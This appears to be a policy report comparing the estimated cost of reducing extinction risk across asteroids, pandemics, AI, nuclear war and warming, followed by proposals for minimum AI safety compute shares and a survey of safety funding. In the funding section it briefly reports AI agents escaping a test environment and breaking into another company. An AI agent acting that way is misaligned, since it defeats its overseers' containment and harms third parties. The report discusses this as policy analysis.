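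### Asteroids

The $36 quadrillion figure comes from combining two works. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that our choices matter mainly for their effects on the far future. They took their asteroid costs from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), which puts the cost of finding the remaining large asteroids at $1.2 billion.

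The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next 100 years, given what astronomers have already ruled out, is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction. They also assume that a warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth, by deflecting the asteroid or by preparing bunkers and food. The survey therefore reduces extinction risk by

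1/150,000,000 × 1% × 5% = 1 in 300 billion.

A basis point is 1 in 10,000, so the price is

$1.2 billion × 300 billion ÷ 10,000 = $36 quadrillion.

That is about 300 times the world's annual output, but no amount of spending could reduce the risk by a basis point, because the whole remaining chance of an impact is less than a ten-thousandth of a basis point.

The impact frequency rests on physical evidence, and Newberry extrapolated the $1.2 billion from past budgets, but the 1% and the 5% are placeholders. Newberry omits both when calculating the value of finding the remaining asteroids, which amounts to assuming that every such impact would cause human extinction and that every warning would be enough to prevent the impact. Omitting them lowers the cost by a factor of 2,000, to $18 trillion per basis point, using the same astronomical data.

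Earlier surveys reduced risk at a much lower cost. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million and found nearly all the largest asteroids, when the chance of an impact seemed to be 1 in 1.5 million per century. With the same two placeholders, the cost comes to $21 trillion per basis point, so the next survey would cost about 1,700 times as much for the same reduction in risk.

Matheny estimated in 2007 that asteroid defence would cost about $2.50 per year of human life saved. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would then save an expected 1.6 trillion years of life, at a cost of $4 trillion. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates that the same reduction would cost $58 billion a year from 2015 to 2100, or about $5 trillion in total. The two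 estimates are close but not fully independent, because AI Impacts borrowed Matheny's guess that a defence would work half the time.

Asteroid detection is worth funding despite these prices. Asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across probably wouldn't cause extinction but could kill 1.9 billion people. Newberry puts the remaining chance of such an impact at 1 in 120,000 per century, which is about 16,000 expected deaths. A $1.2 billion survey that allowed people to prevent nearly all of these deaths would cost about $75,000 per life saved. Even if warnings prevented only a twentieth of them, the cost would be $1.5 million per life, well below what the US government normally pays to save one.

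### Pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered a $250 billion programme to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank had estimated that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the programme would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would try to defeat medical defences.

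"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimated the risk in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The second started from the chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic, through an accident or misuse, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe.

The third method used records of past violence. Terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern continued up to 5 billion deaths, about 1 attack in 70,000 would be that deadly. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that civilisation never recovers from one that deadly, the risk is about 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

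| Method | Extinction risk per century | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 2% | $125 billion |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 trillion to $1.6 quadrillion |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's average of the last two methods | 0.0045% (1 in 22,000) | $55 trillion |

The last row multiplies 1 in 22,000 by the assumed 1%, for a reduction of 1 in 2.2 million. The prices in the table differ by a factor of more than 12,000, although the programme and its assumed effect are the same in every row. The records of attacks and wars are real data, but nearly all the attacks killed a handful of people at most, so the records provide little evidence about an attack that kills billions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary".

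Attributing the whole $250 billion to extinction risk also overstates the price of reducing that risk. Economists expect pandemics to cost $700 billion a year. If better health systems prevented a fifth of that, they would save about $140 billion a year at a cost of $2.5 billion a year, and any protection against extinction would be free. The remaining savings may be smaller because countries have spent heavily on preparedness since the World Bank made its estimate, but the programme would pay for itself even if the savings were much smaller.

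### AI

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, which they consider highly conservative, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The reduction is

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%,

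or a tenth of a basis point, so a full basis point costs $10 billion.

Neither number was measured. Surveys of researchers support a risk of 0.1% or more, but the 1% has no source. An earlier draft, quoted in the critical essay *against longtermism*, simply assumed that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001%. The published version splits that figure into two factors, which explains it but doesn't provide an independent check.

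Their argument depends heavily on the guess. Their most cautious estimate of humanity's future is 100 trillion lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper shows that even a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, with 10 billion lives a century, is enough to reach that number. On this estimate, spending $100 on AI safety is worth as much as saving 100 lives, while spending $100 on mosquito nets saves 0.025. The same amount saves 0.02 lives if spent on pandemics and 0.00003 if spent on asteroids, so AI safety is the only one of the three that does more good per dollar than the nets.

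Other estimates for AI are both higher and lower. The forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* starts from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Assuming 30 years of spending and Ord's 10% estimate of the risk, $3 billion would reduce risk by ten basis points, or $300 million per basis point. On Jones's baseline curve, the first dollars spent reduce risk at a cost of about $900 billion per basis point.

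By Shulman and Thornley's estimate, their $400 billion package would cost at most $40 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduction. But only a small part of the package is for AI, and the estimate is for a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, which is more likely than extinction.

### Food after a nuclear war

The lowest cost estimates are for surviving a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year's food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with research on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

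They measured benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential, so lasting damage short of extinction also counts. One version of their model uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses Sandberg's estimates. The next table multiplies the average inputs for nuclear war. The result is approximate because the full model runs thousands of simulations and also includes smaller food shortages.

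| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years that the preparations remain useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's potential that a war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Potential saved | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| **Price per basis point** | **$530,000** | **$760,000** |

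The AI estimate uses an average risk of about 5.4%. It assumes that doubling the work of a field with 500 researchers would prevent another 3% of AI catastrophes. It also assumes that one more researcher would do 1.4 times as much good as the average of the next 500, and that each new researcher would eventually increase the total number by 2.3. Together, these figures imply that adding one researcher reduces the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. If a researcher's career costs $6 million, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs $57 million. The simulations gave a range of $10 million to $5 billion per basis point.

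In the model, even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on food research had an 84% chance of doing more good than the next dollar for AI safety, or 93% in Sandberg's version. The result depends heavily on the survey and on the authors' judgement. Only eight of the 32 people contacted for the survey replied. Four of those worked with the food research group ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. Studies of false alarms and the decades without a nuclear war provide some evidence about the chance of one, but there is hardly any evidence about how a war would affect humanity's prospects centuries later.

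Using Ord's risk estimates for both dangers reverses the result. The survey version implies that nuclear war would destroy an average of 5% of humanity's potential over 20 years. Ord's estimate of 0.1% per century, or 0.02% over 20 years, raises the price of food preparation to about $130 million per basis point. His 10% estimate for AI lowers the price of reducing AI risk to about $31 million per basis point. This test understates the value of food research because Ord's estimate excludes partial losses, but even a much smaller adjustment could change the ranking.

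Food research has a stronger case as ordinary disaster relief. An earlier study by Denkenberger and others found that preparing for a 10% fall in food production would save lives at $0.20 to $400 each. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety with preparing for a loss of electricity.

### Extreme warming

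AI Impacts based its rough estimate for climate change on a published guess of a 0.01% chance over 200 years that warming has an "infinite impact", a category close to extinction. Keeping greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 would reduce the chance of 6°C of warming from 11% to 1.2%. AI Impacts assumed that the chance of extinction would fall by the same proportion, which is a drop of 0.0088 percentage points.

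Cutting emissions by that much would cost $1.2 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year until 2100, or about $120 trillion to $300 trillion per basis point. Almost all of that money would buy protection against more ordinary damage. Solar geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, or about $100 billion to $1 trillion per basis point. That estimate assumes geoengineering works and adds no risk of its own, and AI Impacts warns that both assumptions might be wrong.

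### Measured and guessed inputs

The table collects the estimates. The nuclear row uses the broader measure of humanity's long-term potential, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

| Danger | Price per basis point | Inputs with some evidence | Main guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, remaining risk | $18 trillion to $36 quadrillion | Impact frequency, survey costs | Chance of extinction after an impact, value of a warning |
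| Pandemics | $125 billion to $1.6 quadrillion | Cost of health systems, past attacks and wars | Chance of extinction, 1% reduction |
| Warming, emission cuts | $120 trillion to $300 trillion | Cost of cutting emissions | Chance of extinction |
| Warming, geoengineering | $100 billion to $1 trillion | Rough cost | Chance of extinction, whether it works safely |
| Nuclear war, resilient foods | $530,000 to $760,000 | Chance of war, research costs | Long-term damage, share prevented |
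| AI | $57 million to $900 billion | Cost of a researcher | Size of the risk, share that money removes |

The AI estimates alone differ by a factor of about 16,000. Given this uncertainty, studying the inputs could be more valuable than acting on the estimates now. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, offers a way to calculate this by estimating how much better people would choose precautions if they knew the true risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research before governments commit large sums on such weak evidence.

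### Why the AI figure looks so cheap

In Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, reducing risk by a given absolute amount costs 5,500 times less for AI than for pandemics. They assume that each programme would remove 1% of the risk it targets. The costs differ because the assumed AI risk is 22 times larger and the AI programme costs $1 billion, compared with $250 billion for the pandemic programme.

The lower cost therefore matters more than the larger risk. But the comparison is between the best spending on AI risk and very unspecialised spending on pandemics. A small, well-aimed AI programme may do as much as a huge expansion of ordinary health care, but a pandemic programme aimed at engineered pathogens might also cost far less than $250 billion. If removing 1% of AI risk also cost $250 billion, the AI price would be $2.5 trillion per basis point.

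The gap between AI and asteroids comes entirely from the size of the risks. The assumed chance of an AI catastrophe is 15 million times the remaining chance of extinction from an asteroid.

The next table shows the AI price when each of Greaves and MacAskill's two guesses is ten times lower or higher.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | $1 billion removes 0.1% of it | Removes 1% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
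| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |

Reducing AI risk is cheaper than reducing asteroid risk throughout the table, even if every large impact would cause extinction and every warning would prevent it. It is also cheaper than reducing pandemic risk if the pandemic figure is $55 trillion. But if the conference survey was right about engineered pandemics, that figure falls to $125 billion. One tenfold error in the AI figures would then make the two about equal, and two such errors would make pandemics eight times cheaper. The ranking of AI above asteroids is much more reliable than its ranking above pandemics. At $530,000, food research would be cheaper than anything in the table, but at $130 million it would cost more than the cheapest entry.

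### Work that makes AI more dangerous

A tenfold error changes the price of reducing AI risk, but safety work that makes AI more capable could also increase the risk, because dangerous systems might arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Suppose $1 billion of safety work directly removes 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. If it also speeds up development and adds back 0.9% of the risk, the net reduction is 0.1%, and the price rises from $10 billion to $100 billion per basis point. If it adds 1.1%, the spending increases the risk overall.

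Denkenberger and colleagues reply that work on either food or AI could backfire, and that a comparison can ignore this because there is no obvious reason to expect it more from one than the other. This isn't convincing. Their own model reduces the benefits of food research by an average of 4% in one version and 0.4% in the other, because governments with a backup food supply might worry less about nuclear war, but it makes no similar deduction for safety research that speeds up AI.

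A better reply compares the amounts of money. Outside safety funding is only about 0.8% of what leading developers may be investing in research capacity. Even if each safety dollar advanced capabilities as much as an ordinary research dollar, a year's progress would arrive only about three days early. Funders can reduce the effect further by choosing projects with little commercial use. This reply fails if a single safety discovery proves very profitable, as training models to follow instructions did, so funders have good reason to consider this possibility for each project rather than assume that anything labeled "safety" helps.

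### The price of the next dollar

Most of these prices are average costs across a whole programme, not marginal costs. AI Impacts argued that average costs from mature fields could make a neglected one such as AI safety look too expensive. That argument was stronger when AI safety received little money.

When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the main funder of AI safety was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They said they weren't sure their conclusions would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best ways to improve the far future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, examines how far the argument extends once others have invested heavily, but reaches no firm conclusion.

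The logarithmic curve that many funders use gives a rough idea of how much the price has risen. Suppose the field had spent $300 million in total when Greaves and MacAskill wrote, and the next $1 billion would have removed 1% of the risk. Donors and governments will have committed roughly $3 billion by the end of 2026. On that curve, another $1 billion would remove only about 0.2% of the risk, and the price would rise from $10 billion to about $51 billion per basis point.

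The price could rise much further. A commenter on *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* expects the world to spend tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars on existential risks over the next few decades, and guesses that extra donations will then do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. That would raise the $10 billion figure to between $100 billion and $1 trillion per basis point. Better research opportunities could offset some of the increase.

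At $51 billion per basis point of risk reduced, AI safety would still be well worth funding for the US government, which should be willing to pay up to $340 billion per basis point to protect Americans alone. For a donor who counts only people alive today, it would cost about $64,000 per life saved, far more than the $5,000 it costs some charities to save a life. But these figures assume a 0.1% risk. At the 3.8% chance of extinction per century implied by the AI experts' 2022 forecasts, the cost would fall to about $1.3 billion per basis point, or $1,700 per life, and AI safety would be the better choice even for that donor.

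## Expert proposals: a fixed share of AI research for safety

Estimates of what it costs to reduce AI risk are too uncertain to base a budget on. Some researchers have proposed the simpler rule of giving safety a fixed share of whatever goes into AI research. The best-known proposal is for at least a third. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety a fifth of its computing power, but it reportedly delivered much less.

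### At least a third

Twenty-four AI experts asked big technology companies and public funders in October 2023 to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, TIME reported. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. The journal *Science* published the group's paper the following May.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that companies can't solve the main safety problems just by training bigger models, and that these problems probably won't disappear as AI improves. They didn't know whether research could solve the problems in time, but thought more of it might help because there had been so little.

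These are good reasons to spend much more than companies did in 2023, but they don't show that the share should be a third. Bengio and colleagues describe that share as comparable to funding for AI capabilities, although a company that met the target could still spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety. Their list of safety problems is also broad enough to include bias and unreliable behaviour in new situations, which companies have commercial reasons to fix.

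The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a similar request. IDAIS (2023) called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. It also called on governments to fund academic and nonprofit work "in at least the same proportion". The Chinese text, included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, describes AI safety as a common global interest that deserves public and private investment.

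Either proposal would require a large increase in safety spending. Leading developers may be investing roughly $240 billion in research capacity in 2026. A third of that is $80 billion, about 42 times the outside funding for AI safety. In one week, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety, a share that would have to rise more than fivefold. A third of the AI spending by Britain's main public research funder would be about £133 million a year, more than twice the AI Security Institute's planned budget.

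Later proposals have often set targets without percentages. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 to encourage enough investment in safety research for it to keep pace with capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). If keeping pace means growing at the same rate, safety's share would stay at its current level, however small. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the US government's AI safety body at least $84 million a year, nearly eight times its 2026 budget. It also proposes that if a company's risky automated research crosses a danger threshold, the company should move resources from that research to safety work and customers.

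### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that amount, based on interviews with about six people familiar with its work. The team received a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

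Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage had worsened after Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. One said it had existed from the start. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to win arguments over chips.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's share at 1–2% of compute. It's unclear whether that means the compute OpenAI had in 2023 or its later, larger supply. Other OpenAI teams also worked on safety, so the figure may understate the company's whole effort.

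The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. It also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. It could keep such a promise by giving safety 20 units a year (5.3% of the total) or even 5 units a year (1.3%).

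OpenAI's experience is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises with no agreed measurement. It doesn't show how a legal minimum would work, because nobody outside the company could check or enforce its promise.

### Minimum shares of computing power

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later, a group of AI forecasters suggested specific shares of AI research to set aside for safety.

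One of their options would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Safety would get at least five-sixths of research compute, more than the third that Bengio and colleagues requested. The forecasters would introduce this strict version around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. Until then, they recommend a trial with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

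A company could meet the safety minimum by relabelling capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of the required safety work, with some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies might keep their best models and code out of the experiments, making the safety research less useful. The project would therefore set the minimum at about 5% at first, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it, and raise it if the research proved worthwhile.

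The customer minimum has loopholes too. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and stop companies from training on customers' data. Auditors with nearly the same access as employees would check that the customers were real.

Dean and Larsen suggest how companies could report the way they divide their compute. In their example, slowing AI development reduces capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. They would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that California requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry serious penalties. Executives might then check the figures more carefully. But employees could still deceive their managers, and a company could move capability research to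 computers it doesn't report.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in accounting can create loopholes even in rules based only on a model's total cost or compute. A minimum share for safety research would be harder to enforce because auditors would also have to judge the purpose of the work. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, writes that some people distrust independent evaluators because of their close ties to the industry.

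None of this yet binds the leading American companies. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

### Who should give up the compute

More compute for safety means less for customers or for capability research. Gan compares these two options by how much service customers would lose under each. His model covers the 18 months before AI surpasses the best human experts.

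If a company takes compute for safety research from customers, they get less service immediately, but new models arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, better models arrive later, and customers wait longer for the chips that become available when that research ends. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

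The next table shows how several policies would change the chance of catastrophe from a starting point of 75%. The one-third row applies Gan's equations to the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, treating compute as the whole research budget.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Service lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
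| Constant share, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 2.1 months | 58% |
| Most safety work early, taken from customers | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 2.1 months | 51% |
| A third of research, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 4.6 months | 46% |
| Constant share, taken from capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 2.1 months | 55% |

Doing most of the safety work early achieves more than four-fifths of the risk reduction of the one-third rule, while customers lose less than half as much. Early safety work protects people for longer, and customers lose less because the company's models are weaker and it has fewer chips at that stage.

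The last row assumes that customers could not use the chips freed when capability research ends. In Gan's main scenario, they could use all of them immediately, so delay is expensive and taking the compute from customers is better. The answer changes if customers could use less than 63.5% of the company's compute after the research ends, or if capability research already takes more than about 64% of compute.

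Anthropic may be above that second limit, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from its capability research, though the rest of the spending also covers free users and internal work. Still, the policy behind his main result, a fall from 75% to 51%, may be the wrong one for Anthropic.

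### What the model assumes about safety research

Gan's risk figures depend on how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge. If *s* is safety's share of compute, the company gains this much knowledge each month:

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/5%)).

The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, and the square root gives diminishing returns to learning that does. If the total knowledge is *K*, the danger at any moment is e<sup>−*K*</sup> times what it would be with no knowledge. After 18 months, the danger is 21% of that level with a 5% share and 12% with a 14.8% share.

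Gan assumed the two halves and the square root. He chose 0.086 to match a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation, which he treated as a 12-month pause, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The project had offered both percentages only "for the sake of example". Gan also calculated a fall from 25% to 14%, but he got it by scaling down the same guess, so it isn't independent support.

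The model also assumes that safety knowledge remains useful for stronger AI models, that safety research doesn't speed up capability research, and that the danger ends when AI surpasses the best experts. If the danger continues, a constant-share policy with the same cost to customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's conclusions about who should give up compute are less sensitive to the size of the risk. The 63.5% limit is the same whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75% or 25%, but it depends on how safety researchers learn. If nine-tenths of their learning needed no dedicated compute, extra chips would achieve little, and slowing capability research would always be the better choice.

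### The case for and against a percentage

A percentage is easy to understand and grows with the industry. The nine largest cloud companies roughly doubled their capital spending in 2026, so a safety target set in dollars would soon have looked small. A legal minimum would also apply to every competitor, so a careful company would lose less than if it acted alone. Companies have strong reasons not to do so, since they will need profits to justify what they spend on expanding AI. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that this spending will exceed $7 trillion across the industry over five years.

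The main weakness of these proposals is that the percentage isn't calculated from the risk. By Parson's formula, the right budget depends on the size of the danger and how well spending reduces it, not on the cost of capability research. Suppose one company spends $9 billion developing the world's most powerful AI and another spends $9 billion on translation software. A one-third rule would require each to spend $3 billion on safety. If the first company could build the same model for half the price, its required safety spending would also halve, although the model would be just as dangerous.

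A minimum share also measures effort instead of results. A company could meet it with badly designed experiments or by counting ordinary product work as safety research, and auditors would find poor research harder to detect than missing chips.

A constant percentage is also inflexible. In Gan's model, it is better to concentrate safety research early. The AI Futures Project wants the biggest slowdown late, when AI is more dangerous but can also help with safety research. Both could be right, but a fixed share would provide neither the early concentration of research nor the late slowdown.

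The project would prefer a limit on risk to a compute share, such as a 1% chance of an AI takeover per month for each leading company. A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design or shutting down a misbehaving model, which a compute share would not. But nobody can measure such a risk accurately, and a hostile government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder but easier to check. The 5% trial is easier to defend than requiring a third immediately, because it would test whether auditors can enforce the rule before much money depends on it.

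### Other industries and public opinion

Aviation, nuclear power and drug development don't offer an obvious percentage to copy, because much of the work in these industries, as in AI, has several purposes. A drug trial tests whether a medicine works and whether it harms patients, and an aircraft engine that fails less often is both safer and cheaper to run. Any estimate of the share spent on safety would depend on how one divided such costs.

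Regulators in some industries instead require companies to show that their products are safe. Bengio and colleagues point to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. They want AI developers to make safety cases as well as spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

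American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to 1 in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project's example of a 1% monthly risk of AI takeover is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, and a takeover would be a much worse disaster. However, aircraft engineers can test parts repeatedly and study past crashes, while nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

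Polls show support for AI safety rules but don't measure what share of AI research the public wants devoted to safety. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. Someone could agree with the majority in both polls and still think that a third of research is too much or too little.

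## Funding histories: who pays, and whether AI takes money from other risks

A legal minimum for spending on safety research would make AI companies pay for it whether or not anyone else did. Without one, safety work outside the companies depends mainly on a few wealthy donors, while governments pay for nearly all asteroid and nuclear work. The donors can act much faster than governments, but more and more of their money will come from AI shares, so a fall in the market could sharply reduce safety funding. There is little evidence that AI has taken money from work on other catastrophes, though it has probably taken people and attention.

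### Public budgets and private donors

NASA looks for asteroids because Congress ordered it to, and Congress funds the work through yearly spending laws. Nuclear inspections depend on treaties and on compulsory contributions from member countries. These arrangements are hard to end quickly, but they don't guarantee enough money, as NASA's missed deadline for finding asteroids shows.

AI safety depends much more on the decisions of individual funders than nuclear security does. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of donors' commitments in 2025 and is forecast to account for about 56% in 2026. Together, Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are forecast to account for 90% in 2026. When the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field, it withdrew about a third of the private money but less than 1% of all spending on nuclear security. If Coefficient Giving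 left AI safety, more than half of all outside funding would disappear.

Dependence on one funder also leaves gaps. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures, decides not to support. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, suggested that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He argued that if a second opinion improved decisions about $20 billion of future grants by 10%, that alone would be worth $2 billion. The 10% is a guess, and a reader replied that a new $1 billion foundation would bring a smaller improvement, partly because the two funders would fund many of the same things.

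The main advantage of private money is speed. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Congress took seven months to approve new money for Zika. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Faster approval probably lets more bad grants through, but that may be acceptable if powerful AI is only a few years away.

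### Independence and accountability

Donors can also pay for criticism that companies and governments wouldn't fund. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the arrangement by arguing that governments move too slowly and "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves".

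The donors have ties to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That removes the personal financial motive, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties. Its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when the foundation chose him, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

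Nuclear security has a similar problem, since NNSA both makes American warheads and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. Alexandra Toma, who has long worked with donors in the field, argues that governments' nuclear policies need an outside check. Her *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) describes private donors as paying for independent research and public campaigns. In both fields, the organisations that create much of the danger also pay for much of the safety work, and a few donors support their critics. Asteroid defence does not have this conflict of interest because the hazard is natural.

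Public money comes with more outside checks than private money. NASA's inspector general could examine the asteroid programme and publish its failings. Nobody has the same power over a foundation's grants, and outsiders know even less about safety work inside AI companies, as OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research showed.

The political theorist Rob Reich debated large-scale giving with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich considers it an exercise of power that deserves public scrutiny, especially since taxpayers subsidise it. He wants donors to pay for long experiments and then ask legislatures to adopt the successful ones. Berger sees large gifts as similar to small ones, and argues that governments neglect people who can't vote for them, such as foreigners who need a malaria vaccine. The same argument applies to future generations. It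 is a good reason to let donors fund work that governments ignore, but it gives no way to tell whether they are wasting the money.

### Fortunes made from AI

Future donations depend increasingly on the value of the companies whose products the recipients study. In May 2026, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Including the shares that Anthropic's founders and employees were likely to give away raised the estimate to about $370 billion. If donors gave away 10% of this total a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion annually, or up to $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors gave faster.

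Anthropic's stock market listing in November made part of this wealth easier to value. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and $87.64 on the third. The next table values Anthropic shares at $87.64 and uses Ransohoff's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation. The Anthropic figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), adjusted to the same share price where necessary.

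| Source of donations | Approximate value | How firm the commitment is | When the money could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | A nonprofit already owns the stake | It plans to give $1 billion in 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has transferred the shares to a subsidiary | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares, with company matching | $70 billion | Pledged through a company programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
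| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

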